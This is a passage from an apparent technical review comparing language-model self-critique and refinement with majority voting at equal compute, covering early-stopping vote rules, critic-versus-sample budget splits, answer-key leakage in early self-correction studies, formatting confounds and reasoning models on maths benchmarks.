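A refined answer should be compared with a majority vote over as many samples as the same compute would allow. Comparing it with a single sample credits the critique with gains that extra compute alone might have produced.

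The rejection share q follows from the rates in the earlier example, where a is the starting accuracy, d the share of wrong answers the critic flags and f its false-alarm rate:

$$q = (1-a)\,d + a\,f$$

At a starting accuracy of 60 per cent, the example critic rejects 44 per cent of solutions, so a round uses as much compute as 1.9 votes with the short critique and 4.9 with the long one. Refinement reached 63.6 per cent from this starting point. Two votes would have reached only 60 per cent, because the tie-break picks at random when two answers disagree. Five votes would have reached between 68.3 and 92.8 per cent, depending on how much the wrong answers agree. With the same four rates, refinement therefore beats voting for about the same compute if the critique is short and loses if it is long. A long critique is worth the extra compute only if it produces better verdicts or more repairs.

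At a starting accuracy of 90 per cent, the critic rejects 26 per cent of solutions. More than two thirds of those are correct, so most of the compute used for revision goes to correct answers.

Compute rises quickly with further rounds. Suppose the loop runs for at most three rounds and stops when the critic accepts, and the critic rejects 60 per cent of solutions each time. On average, the loop uses as much compute as 3.2 votes with the short critique and 9.0 with the long one. If the policy model revises in all three rounds regardless of the verdict, the figures are 5.5 and 14.5.

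### Stopping a vote early

A vote often has a clear winner long before the last sample. Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, introduced a rule called Adaptive-Consistency, which draws one sample at a time and checks the count after each. If the leading answer has v₁ votes and the runner-up v₂, the rule computes the probability that the leader really is the more likely of the two:

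$$\frac{\int_0^{1/2} x^{v_2}(1-x)^{v_1}\,dx}{\int_0^{1} x^{v_2}(1-x)^{v_1}\,dx}$$

This assumes that, before any samples, every split between the two answers is equally plausible. Sampling stops when the probability passes 95 per cent, which takes four matching answers in a row (96.9 per cent, compared with 93.8 per cent after three). If one vote goes to the other answer, the leading answer needs six. At nine votes to one, the probability is 99.4 per cent.

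Aggarwal and colleagues tested a rule for stopping the vote early, with a cap of 40 samples. On three sets of school word problems, including GSM8K, the rule used 13.8 samples on average and reached 73.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 73.2 per cent for the full vote. The saving depends on how consistent the model's answers are. Across all the reasoning tasks in the study, GPT-3.5 needed an average of 10.0 samples and the weaker Vicuna-13B needed 21.7.

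The rule predicts only which answer will win the vote, so four copies of the same wrong answer stop the sampling as readily as four correct ones. The 95 per cent figure is also weaker than it sounds, because checking after every sample gives the rule many opportunities to stop on a chance run of matching answers. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) describes newer rules whose error guarantee holds no matter when sampling stops.

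Other successors use different criteria for when to stop sampling. Early-Stopping Self-Consistency, from *Escape Sky-high Cost* (2024), draws samples in small batches and stops when all the answers in a batch agree. The samples within a batch can run in parallel. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) reviews rules that also use the model's token probabilities or a trained network's estimate of each solution's quality. It also covers methods that share one budget across many questions and give more samples to the uncertain ones. In *CGES*, Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues (2025) used the model's confidence in each answer to cut the average from 16 calls to 6.7 on five reasoning benchmarks, and stayed within 0.4 points of the full vote's accuracy.

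*From Discovery to Decision* (2026) compares several rules for stopping a vote early with a full vote of 16 on multiple-choice questions. Adaptive-Consistency saved 41 per cent of the calls and changed 0.3 per cent of the answers. Stopping after a unanimous batch of four saved 37 per cent and changed 0.45 per cent. The safest rule stops once one answer has nine of the 16 possible votes, so it cannot change the result. It saved 22 per cent. The savings may differ in mathematics, where a question can have any number of wrong answers.

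All of these rules wait for each solution to finish, and sequential sampling gives up much of voting's speed advantage. *MARS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by counting votes while the solutions are still in progress. In the paper's simulations, 512 solutions run in parallel. Every 2,048 tokens, the software copies each unfinished solution, adds an instruction to stop thinking and answer, records the answer and discards the copy. A small statistical model, fitted to 16 finished solutions to the same question, estimates how likely each unfinished solution is to change its answer. The run ends when the leading answer's margin over every rival is larger than the expected loss from such changes. Each solution that switches from the leading answer to a rival reduces the margin over that rival by two votes, but the rule assumes a smaller loss than this worst case because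 solutions that change their answers rarely all switch to the same one.

Chen, Li and colleagues tested MARS with three reasoning models on three contests from 2025, including AIME. It saved 25 to 47 per cent of the tokens, not counting the short probes that read off the answers, and changed accuracy by less than a percentage point in every case. A simpler rule, which stops once the leading answer has stayed the same for several checks, did badly on hard questions, and in one setting it cut accuracy from 70 to 35 per cent. On one problem, 89 per cent of the solutions first settled on the same wrong answer, which led until the right one overtook it midway through the run.

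In Aggarwal and colleagues' experiment on word problems, majority voting with early stopping used an average of 13.8 samples and was practically as accurate as voting over 40, so a refinement method using the same compute as those 13.8 samples would have had to beat that accuracy.

Token counts leave out the compute that voting uses to match equivalent answers, such as 1/√3 and √3/3, usually by computer algebra. Chen, Koenig and Dilkina (2025), in *Iterative Deepening Sampling for Large Language Models*, point out that the number of comparisons can grow with the square of the number of samples, and that comparing answers sometimes takes as long as generating the solutions. A vote over 16 samples needs at most 120 comparisons, while one over 512 needs up to 130,816. AIME avoids this problem because every answer is an integer.

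### Skipping the answers a critic accepts

Refinement saves computation when the policy model rewrites only the solutions the critic rejects. *Solve-Detect-Verify*, by Zhong, Li and colleagues, returns a solution immediately if the critic finds no error. Otherwise, the policy model writes one new solution using the critic's feedback. The critic also uses both quick and slow checks, which reduces the critique length C.

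Skipping revisions reduces only the last term of the formula. Even if the critic accepted every solution, a round with the 3,500-token critique would use as much compute as 4.5 votes. When critiques are long, shortening them or critiquing only doubtful solutions saves far more compute than skipping revisions.

Skipping also makes compute use hard to predict. Mirzaei ran Reflexion, a relative of Self-Refine that retries only when the model judges its own answer wrong, for up to three rounds. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, approved its first answer on all 300 questions, so it never revised and used about as much compute as a single sample. The 3-billion-parameter model approved its first answer on 77 per cent of GSM8K questions and 31 per cent of MATH-500 questions, using as much compute as 2.4 and 4.7 votes respectively. How often such a method revises should be reported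 alongside its accuracy, since a run that scores well with little compute may contain no refinement.

### More solutions or more checks?

Singhi and colleagues asked how to divide a fixed compute budget between writing solutions and checking them. One option is to use the whole budget to write solutions and take a majority vote. The other is to write fewer solutions and have a critic check each one several times. In each check, the critic reasons through the solution step by step and ends with "Yes" or "No". A solution's score is the average probability of "Yes" over its checks, and the procedure returns the highest-scoring solution. The policy model doesn't revise its solutions, so the experiment measures only the value of the critic's verdicts.

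In votes, N solutions with V checks each cost

$$N(1 + \lambda V)$$

where λ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution. Singhi and colleagues set λ from the token limits, not from measured lengths. It was 2 for the critics they trained, which could write 2,048 tokens against 1,024 for a solution, and 1 for untrained critics. The formula leaves out the tokens a critic reads, which makes checking look somewhat cheaper than it is.

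With 32 checks per solution, Llama-3.1-8B matched majority voting with four times as many solutions, but used about 16 times the total compute. At λ = 2, a check takes twice the compute of a solution, so each solution with its checks takes as much compute as 65 votes. Earlier studies compared the two methods at the same number of solutions, which makes checking look efficient.

To train a critic, Singhi and colleagues had the policy model write four solutions to each of the 7,500 MATH training problems. GPT-4o, which could see the reference solutions, then wrote four checks of each solution. They kept the checks with the right verdict, balanced the "Yes" and "No" verdicts, and trained a copy of the policy model on them. For the two larger models, they used the policy model itself as the critic and prompted it to check solutions.

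The main experiments used up to 256 solutions and 32 checks per solution on 128 random MATH test problems and the AIME questions from 2024 and 2025. The table's third column shows the computation that checking needed to match voting's best result. The last two columns show the largest reported gain over voting and the computation it required. Both computation figures are multiples of voting's.

| Policy model and critic | Benchmark | To match voting | Gain over voting | Cost of that gain |
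|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained critic | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained critic | AIME 2024 | 16× | nearly double | 256× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained critic | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, untrained critic | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B, untrained critic | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions. Checking matched voting when given very roughly the compute of 1,000 votes, and reached its 3.8 per cent gain at about 16,000, close to the largest budget tested. Below the 1,000-vote budget, voting was the better use of compute. The gains are also small given how few questions were tested. On 128 problems, 3.8 per cent is at most five problems, and on the 30 AIME 2025 questions, 2.5 per cent is less than one. The AIME 2024 gain is much larger in relative terms, but there the critic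 was helping a weak model on a hard exam.

Within MATH, the gain from checking also varied with difficulty. At high compute budgets, it improved on voting by up to 30 per cent in relative terms on the hardest level of problems, and by much less on the easiest. Voting fails most often on hard problems, so a good critic has more errors to correct there.

Singhi and colleagues also worked out how best to split a given compute budget between generating solutions and checking them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best number of solutions grew as the budget to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per solution as the budget to the power 0.39. With 100 times the budget, the best split would have about 14 times as many solutions and six times as many checks on each. The best number of solutions also grew faster than the best number of checks for the two other models they fitted, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.3-70B.

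The trained Llama critic reached the same accuracy as an untrained one with up to 16 times less computation. Even so, most settings needed at least 32 checks per solution for competitive results. This suggests that a single check is noisy, and critique-then-refine normally acts on only one.

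## Does a model gain more from criticising its own answer or from voting, at equal cost?

On mathematics questions with a short final answer, voting usually improves accuracy more than self-critique does. In the most careful comparison so far that gave both methods the same number of tokens, three rounds of self-critique left accuracy almost the same as that of a single solution, while voting raised it by 2 to 6 points. Many studies that favour self-critique compared it with only a single answer, and some of its best-known gains came from a loop that used the answer key.

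### Loops that consulted the answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, examined why early papers had reported large gains from self-correction. Two of the methods they studied, RCI and Reflexion, compared each new answer with the known correct answer and stopped as soon as the two matched, so they could correct wrong answers but never replace a right one.

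Huang and colleagues reproduced this set-up on GSM8K and then took the answer key away. In each round, the model reviewed its previous answer for problems and then answered the question again with the review in view. With the key, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9 to 84.3 per cent and GPT-4 from 95.5 to 97.5. Without it, every model they tested got worse:

| Model | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
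|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

GPT-3.5 answered all 1,319 test questions. The other models each answered 200, so GPT-4's loss after two rounds is 13 questions. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the review prompt on the last two models. Llama-2 scored between 43.5 and 58.0 per cent after one round, depending on the wording, but no wording raised either model above the score of its first answers.

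Self-critique repaired some answers. In one question, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of guests don't show up. She invites 16 friends, and each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the four absent friends and then multiplied the other 12 by 0.75, which counts the absences twice and gives $18. Its review wrongly identified the 0.75 bags per guest, a figure given in the question, as the error, but the new calculation correctly gave 12 bags and $24. Across GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, and when it did change the answer, it more often broke a correct one than fixed a wrong one.

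Huang and colleagues found a different problem with one of Self-Refine's largest gains, which came on a task that required writing sentences containing given words. The prompt for the first draft did not clearly ask for all the words, but the feedback prompt did. When they added that instruction to the first prompt, the first drafts covered 81.8 per cent of the words, more than Self-Refine had reached after revision. Revising these drafts lowered the figure to 75.1 per cent.

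### Giving every method the same budget

Even without the answer key, a comparison must account for the cost of the extra calls. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, gave each method at most 20 model calls or 10,000 tokens per question, counting input and output. Voting used 20 samples. Reflexion, which retries only when a judge marks its answer wrong, could make up to ten attempts with nine reflections between them. Voting was usually ahead, both on GSM8K and MATH and on other kinds of question. Reflexion did worst of the three main methods, behind voting and debate between copies of the model.

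They traced Reflexion's weakness to its judge. Reflexion beat voting by a wide margin when its answers were checked against the answer key. When GPT-4 judged them instead, the advantage disappeared, and Reflexion did only slightly better than it did with random judgments.

When GPT-4 judged GSM8K answers with one-word verdicts, it accepted 99.2 per cent of right answers but also 84.4 per cent of wrong ones. These figures imply that about 93 per cent of the answers were right, so GPT-4 flagged only about one wrong answer per 100 questions, and repairing every flagged error would have raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. On MATH it flagged roughly 21 wrong answers and five right ones per 100 questions, which leaves much more room for repair. Letting GPT-4 reason before its verdict raised the accuracy of the verdicts only from 78.8 to 79.4 per cent on 160 solutions.

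The same verdicts were more useful for weighting votes. When Wang, Jain and colleagues weighted each vote by the model's confidence in its own answer, the result beat plain voting on GSM8K and MATH but did worse on their other three datasets.

The study's main weakness is its small sample of 100 questions per dataset. It also reported no confidence intervals or significance tests. Mirzaei estimates that a sample of 100 questions leaves an uncertainty of about 3 to 8 points either way, which is more than many of the differences in question.

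### An equal-cost comparison with error bars

Mirzaei repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. Every method answered the same questions, and none had access to the answer key.

To measure how accurate voting is for a given number of tokens, Mirzaei had each model write 16 independent solutions to every question. Mirzaei then simulated a vote over N samples by drawing N of the 16 at random, 200 times, and recording the result of each vote and the tokens in those N solutions. For the 7B model on MATH-500, the resulting curve of accuracy against tokens rises from 67.9 per cent for one sample (536 tokens) to 74.4 per cent for 16 (8,578 tokens). Self-Refine with three rounds used 2,627 tokens, about as many as five samples, so Mirzaei compared it with the voting accuracy at that point on the curve, 73.0 per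 cent. The curve is a straight line between measured points, which slightly understates the accuracy of voting and so favours the other methods.

For each comparison, Mirzaei resampled the 150 questions 10,000 times to get a 95 per cent interval for the difference in accuracy, and corrected for testing several methods at once. The table shows the accuracy of the two methods that always revise. Forced Reflexion is Mirzaei's variant of Reflexion, in which the model reflects and tries again three times regardless of how it rates its answer. Each majority vote used as many tokens as the method to its left in the table.

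| Model, benchmark | One greedy solution | Self-Refine | Vote | Forced Reflexion | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0 | 72.0 | 78.3 | 71.3 | 76.3 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 53.6 | 43.3 | 52.3 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.1 | 83.3 | 88.6 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 63.7 | 60.7 | 64.9 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.3 | 87.3 | 92.9 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 | 63.3 | 73.5 |

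Self-Refine exactly matched the accuracy of one greedy solution in five of the six settings and got four fewer questions right in the other, while using about as many tokens as five or six samples. Forced Reflexion never scored higher than the greedy solution. Equal accuracy could mean that the revisions changed nothing, or that they corrected as many answers as they spoiled, but five exact matches in six settings suggest that most answers stayed the same.

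The gap did not close with larger models. At 7B, Self-Refine scored 3.6 points below the equal-cost vote on GSM8K and 6.3 points below it on MATH-500. Forced Reflexion scored 5.5 and 10.1 points below the vote on the same benchmarks. All four differences were significant after correction within each setting.

Mirzaei's 36 comparisons also covered a single greedy solution, a method that plans before solving, ordinary Reflexion, debate, and best-of-eight, in which the model picks the best of its own eight samples. No method was significantly better than voting. Methods did significantly worse than voting in ten comparisons, all involving Self-Refine, forced Reflexion or best-of-eight. After a stricter correction across all 36 comparisons, only two of these differences remained significant, forced Reflexion with the 7B model and best-of-eight with the 3B model, both on MATH-500.

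The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 5 or 6 points, so any one method could still have a small benefit. But the three methods in which the model always judged or rewrote its own work scored below voting in all 18 of their comparisons. Only six of the 36 estimates were above voting, and all six came from methods that used about as many tokens as one solution.

Two of those six come from ordinary Reflexion with the 1.5B model, which beat voting by 3.9 points on GSM8K and 1.7 on MATH-500. These results are not evidence about reflection, because that model never revised an answer. When Mirzaei forced the same model to reflect, it scored 5.0 points below voting on GSM8K and 9.0 below on MATH-500.

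### Picking the best of eight, or counting them

Best-of-eight allows the cleanest test of how well a model judges its own answers. The model writes eight solutions, reads them all and picks the one it judges most likely to be right. Mirzaei compared this with a majority vote over the same eight solutions, so only the last step differed.

| Model, benchmark | Model picks | Most common answer | Questions where they differ | Model right when only one of them is |
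|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3 | 79.3 | 30 of 150 | 12.5% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7 | 58.0 | 55 of 150 | 9.5% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0 | 89.3 | 17 of 150 | 21.4% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0 | 69.3 | 48 of 150 | 3.6% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7 | 92.7 | 8 of 150 | 20.0% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3 | 72.7 | 24 of 150 | 33.3% |

Majority voting scored higher in every setting, by 1.3 to 17.3 points, although the two gaps at 7B are small enough to be chance. The 1.5B model picked the first solution on the list about three quarters of the time, which suggests it was favouring that position rather than judging the solutions.

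The last two columns show why the gap narrows with model size. The larger model's pick matches the most common answer more often, so there are fewer questions on which it can lose to voting. When the two disagree and one of them is right, the most common answer is still usually the right one. Picking would have to be right in more than half of these cases to overtake voting. At 7B there are only five such cases from GSM8K and six from MATH-500, too few to show whether the share that picking gets right is rising.

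### How far the result can be trusted

The most serious complication is that Mirzaei capped every call at 1,024 tokens, which cut off some long MATH-500 solutions before they reached a final answer. Methods that rely on one solution lost 10 per cent or more of their answers this way. Best-of-eight and debate lost fewer than 1 per cent, because only some of their solutions need to finish, and voting benefits for the same reason. Part of voting's lead may therefore come from losing fewer answers to the cap rather than from better reasoning.

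Mirzaei checked this by keeping only the questions to which every method and every sample gave a readable answer. For the 7B model on MATH-500, that left 109 of the 150. Self-Refine's deficit shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points and just missed significance. Best-of-eight went from 2.4 points behind voting to 2.7 ahead, which was significant. But the 109 questions are easier than the full set, since the check removes the ones that need long solutions. On hard questions, voting has a real advantage because it can still produce an answer when a few solutions are unfinished, though raising the cap could provide much of the same benefit.

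The methods also differed in temperature, with Self-Refine and both versions of Reflexion run at 0 and the votes using samples at 0.7. To see whether this handicapped the refining methods, Mirzaei compared one greedy (temperature 0) solution with one sampled at 0.7. In five of the six settings the difference could have been chance, and in the sixth (3B on MATH-500) the greedy solution was 5.7 points better. So the refining methods did not start from worse solutions. Temperature 0 might still make a model more likely to repeat its first answer when it revises, which the experiment does not test.

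The critique prompt asked the model to point out errors in reasoning or arithmetic, specifically and briefly. It gave no examples, whereas the original Self-Refine prompts included worked examples. Each method had one prompt and one set of settings, since tuning them would have required the answer key. A better critique prompt might narrow the gap, but to close it at 7B, the prompt would have to add 4 to 6 points at no extra cost.

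Counting input tokens would probably increase voting's advantage. Mirzaei could reconstruct the input only for best-of-eight, which used 1.25 to 1.42 input tokens per output token, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for voting. With input included, best-of-eight's deficit on MATH-500 grew from 8.1 to 9.3 points at 1.5B and from 14.1 to 16.8 at 3B. Counting input would also make Self-Refine compare less favourably with voting.

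The intervals account for the choice of questions but not for random variation between runs, because Mirzaei ran each random method only once. The largest model has 7 billion parameters, and larger models may judge their own work better.

### Debate between copies of a model

In a debate, several copies of a model answer the question, read each other's solutions and update their answers, for one or more rounds. A majority vote among the copies then gives the final answer, as in ordinary voting. Debate is a useful comparison with self-critique because each copy gets comments and alternatives from the other copies.

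Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers to the whole GSM8K test set. One round of debate, which uses six responses, reached 83.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 85.3 per cent for a majority vote over six samples. A second round brought the total to nine responses and left accuracy at 83.0 per cent, while a vote over nine samples reached 88.2 per cent. The early case for debate was based on comparing it with a vote over three samples, which scored 82.5 per cent.

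Wang, Jain and colleagues suggest a reason. They had six copies of GPT-3.5 debate and found that the answers became less varied after every round. Voting depends on wrong answers differing from one another, so it loses its advantage when the copies persuade each other of the same wrong answer.

Later studies with more models largely agree. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models and found that debate raised accuracy on GSM8K by 3.3 points over a single answer. Debate had no distinguishable advantage over a vote across nine samples, which used the same number of responses. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. Averaged over ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6 per cent after one round to 87.2 per cent after two, then stayed flat up to five. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found debate slightly ahead of voting on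 average, with many wins and losses that mostly cancelled out.

The tokens used for reading explain much of this. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) compared debate and voting at 980 points with matched token budgets. Voting was at least as accurate as debate at 93 per cent of them, and debate was significantly ahead at 0.5 per cent. The gap was largest when the budget was tight, because each debating copy of the model uses part of the budget to read the other copies' solutions. It almost vanished when the budget was generous. Self-refinement did worse than debate as rounds accumulated. It uses tokens to reread its draft in every round and has no final vote to recover from a bad revision.

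Self-critique and debate do not always rank in the same order. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), Ministral-3-8B scored 24.7 per cent with a single answer on GSM-Hard, a harder version of GSM8K. Debate lowered the score to 20.7 per cent, while having copies of the model revise their own answers in isolation raised it to 48.3 per cent. This large gain is measured against a single answer, so it does not show how a vote using the same number of tokens would have scored.

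### Studies that find self-critique useful

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case for self-critique. The study tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on logic problems, reasoning puzzles, expert exam questions and word games. Each model answered at temperature 0 and then revised its answer with no outside information. When results were pooled across the models, the revised answers were significantly better than the first answers on every benchmark.

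Gains were largest where an answer is easy to check. In the satisfiability problem (SAT), the model must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause of a formula holds. Finding such values is hard, but checking them only requires going through the clauses. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 75.6 to 93.6 per cent and Mistral Large's from 34.6 to 65.0 per cent, and no model changed more than 2.1 per cent of the answers from right to wrong.

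The large gains from self-critique on SAT do not necessarily show that critique is better than sampling, because a program can check sampled answers. A model could write two independent answers, and the program could accept any answer that satisfies the formula. If all formulas were equally hard for the model, Haiku would reach about 94 per cent this way and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite about 85, compared with the 93.6 and 82.9 they reached through self-critique. Mistral would reach only 57, so for that model self-critique looks better than a second attempt.

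The results on expert exam questions look much more like guessing. On 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek V3.1's score rose from 13.5 to 20.0 per cent. Only ten of its 27 initially right answers stayed right, while 30 wrong answers became right. By the break-even formula, these rates would lower the score of any model that starts above about 22 per cent.

The closest result for mathematics comes from Multistep Arithmetic, one of 23 reasoning tasks. Revision added 6.1 points there, averaged over the five models, but subtracted 2.1 points on Geometric Shapes. Across the 23 tasks, the gain tended to be larger where answers were easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65) and where the task needed more reasoning (0.54), according to scores by two language models. Most competition questions are hard to check, since confirming an answer often takes as much work as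 finding it.

Stav and colleagues compared revised answers, which took two or three model calls, with first answers, which took one. They list voting among the methods they left for later work, so their study shows where revision improves an answer but not whether voting would have improved it more.

Two other studies come closer to this comparison. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) presents Self-Thought, in which the model first writes an abstract description of the task and then uses it to solve the task again. Self-Thought scored higher than voting on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. However, the paper's discussion of voting assumes equal numbers of responses and ignores their length, and with 30 questions a year, a lead can easily be due to chance. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), revision with an explicit critique did better than revision without one in most settings, especially for weaker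 models. That method also votes over several revised solutions, so its gains do not come from self-critique alone.

### When a repaired format counts as a repaired answer

A revision can raise the score without changing the answer. Suppose a model solves a question correctly but runs out of tokens before it writes the final line. The grading program finds no answer and marks the solution wrong. If the model then reviews its work and ends with a properly formatted answer, the program marks it right, and the model appears to have corrected a mistake.

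Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated the two effects. They split the change in accuracy after revision into three parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \Delta_{\text{content}} + \Delta_{\text{recover}} + \Delta_{\text{loss}}$$

The content part is repairs minus breakages on questions where the grading program could read both the first and the revised answer. The recovery part counts unreadable first answers that became readable and correct. The loss part is negative and counts correct first answers that became unreadable. The three parts add up exactly to the total because the program marks every unreadable answer wrong.

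Each model revised every answer up to twice, without outside information. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The MATH results cover only the three easier levels.

| Model | Benchmark | Total change | From changed answers | From readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | GSM8K | +1.0 | −0.3 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | MATH | +8.5 | +0.5 | +8.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | GSM8K | +1.8 | +0.3 | +1.5 |
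| Qwen3.5-9B | MATH | +10.3 | 0.0 | +10.2 |
| Gemma-4-12B | MATH | +3.0 | 0.0 | +3.0 |

An apparent 10-point gain on MATH came with no net improvement in the answers. When both the original and revised answers were readable, these models changed fewer than 1 per cent of their answers. This fits Mirzaei's finding that Self-Refine produced no net gain. The smallest models changed readable answers more often, usually for the worse. Qwen3.5-2B changed 15.5 per cent of its GSM8K answers and lost 2.3 points.

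The same effect can make revision look harmful. With an earlier set of prompts that invited a long second solution, revision lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on GSM8K by 6.8 points. Readability accounted for 6.5 of those points, mostly because the revised solutions ran out of tokens. With shorter prompts and a higher token limit, revision instead raised accuracy by one point. The same effect could explain some of the disagreement between earlier studies.

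A first solution without a readable answer might still contain a real mistake that the revision fixed. To test this, Chen, Qu and Wang took the unfinished first solutions, added a phrase asking for the final answer, and let the model write at most 32 more tokens. For Qwen3.5-4B on GSM8K, this recovered the right answer in 63.5 per cent of cases, compared with 19.2 per cent for the full revision. On MATH, the phrase recovered 38 per cent for the 4B model and 39 per cent for the 9B model, compared with roughly 43 and 47 per cent for the revision. So on MATH, at most 32 extra tokens were enough to achieve most of what the revision did. They describe this test as exploratory because they saw the program that read the answers fail and then adjusted it.

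A second test kept the written reasoning fixed and forced the model to finish with an answer in a readable form. This closed a median of 71 per cent of the gap between the total change and the part due to content. The test covered GSM8K and multiple-choice questions but not MATH, where answers take too many forms, so the evidence for the largest mathematical gains is weaker.

Chen, Qu and Wang also reran a published prompt that tells the model to keep its answer if it is confident and update it otherwise. In the original study, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74.9 to 78.5 per cent, including a final step that settles disagreements between the two answers. With the same prompts, accuracy fell from 81.8 to 81.5 per cent for Qwen3.5-4B and from 89.5 to 88.2 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B. OpenAI has retired the original model, so nobody can repeat the first experiment exactly.

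### Larger models

Few studies compare self-critique with voting on large models at an equal budget, and Wang, Jain and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4 date from 2024. More recent work on large models mostly measures only one of the two methods.

Chen, Qu and Wang tested self-critique on two much bigger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. Revision raised Hy3's accuracy on GSM8K by 8.0 points, and Nemotron's by 9.0 on GSM8K and 15.5 on MATH, but the content part of the gain was exactly zero in all three cases. The program could not read between 22 and 38 per cent of the first answers, so the content figures describe only the solutions that finished. For those solutions, self-critique produced no gain for voting to beat.

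Voting also adds little when the questions are easy for a strong model. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found gains under 2 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 models, using about 20 times as many tokens as a single answer. On MATH-500, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell when the vote used more than 15 samples. When a model solves most questions in one pass, its samples are nearly identical, and neither voting nor criticism can improve its answers much. An informative equal-cost test on such models would need questions that they often get wrong.

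## Does the comparison change for models trained to reason at length?

Majority voting still beats repeated revision in most tests of reasoning models on competition mathematics. One study found that revision won by a wide margin, but its largest gains came from models not designed for long reasoning, and it tightly limited the length of each solution. Revision did best in programming, with a model trained on the full cycle of writing, checking and revising.

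A reasoning model already critiques and refines its answer to some extent within one chain of thought. It reaches a candidate answer, checks it, often after writing "Wait", and sometimes replaces it. Another round of criticism may only repeat these checks. But reinforcement learning has also rewarded such models for long chains that recover from mistakes, so they may revise better than the small models in Mirzaei's equal-cost tests, where voting won.

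### Revision inside one long chain

*First Try Matters* (2025) reports that over 90 per cent of the reflections in long chains of thought left the model's existing answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, tested whether longer chains of reasoning make reasoning models more accurate. They used QwQ (an early Alibaba reasoning model), DeepSeek-R1, several smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and LIMO, another open model. For each question they sampled five solutions and sorted them by length. The longest were about twice as long as the shortest, but accuracy did not rise consistently with length. When a model got a question right in some samples and wrong in others, its correct solutions were shorter on average. This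 does not prove that extra reasoning reduces accuracy, since a solution that goes wrong early may run on for longer.

They therefore tested revision directly on 90 AIME questions from 2022 to 2024. They took a finished solution, deleted the final answer, and added "Wait" or "Alternatively", whichever the model rated more probable, to make the model continue. They repeated this for 40 steps. QwQ and the smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, became steadily less accurate. LIMO and the distilled models with 14 and 32 billion parameters improved at first and then fluctuated, and their corrections levelled off after about ten steps.

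For every model, fewer than 10 per cent of revisions corrected a wrong answer. QwQ and the 1.5B model changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than they corrected wrong ones. The 32B model kept its original wrong answer in 72 per cent of revisions, the 14B model in 70, the 1.5B model in 58, LIMO in 54 and QwQ in 32. QwQ was the most likely to abandon a wrong answer, but it usually replaced it with another wrong one.

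Zeng and colleagues also compared revision with independent sampling for the same number of generated tokens. Independent solutions included a right answer more often. When a vote chose the final answer, the two methods were closer in accuracy at small budgets, because adding a second solution cannot improve a vote. The 32B model benefited from revision only up to about 10,000 tokens, while its accuracy with voting kept rising, from 59.8 per cent with two solutions to 72.9 per cent with 16. Revision was therefore useful for this model mainly when the budget was too small for a vote among three solutions.

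Since right solutions tended to be shorter, Zeng and colleagues also tried a vote that takes length into account. If c solutions give an answer and their average length is l tokens, the answer's score is

$$s = \frac{c}{\log l}$$

With 16 solutions, this changed AIME accuracy by −0.5 to +2.2 points. With two solutions, it worked as a tie-breaker and improved four of the five models by 1.6 to 4.2 points.

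### Eight revisions against eight votes

Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tested revision between separate solutions in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*. They tested Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 30 questions of AIME 2025.

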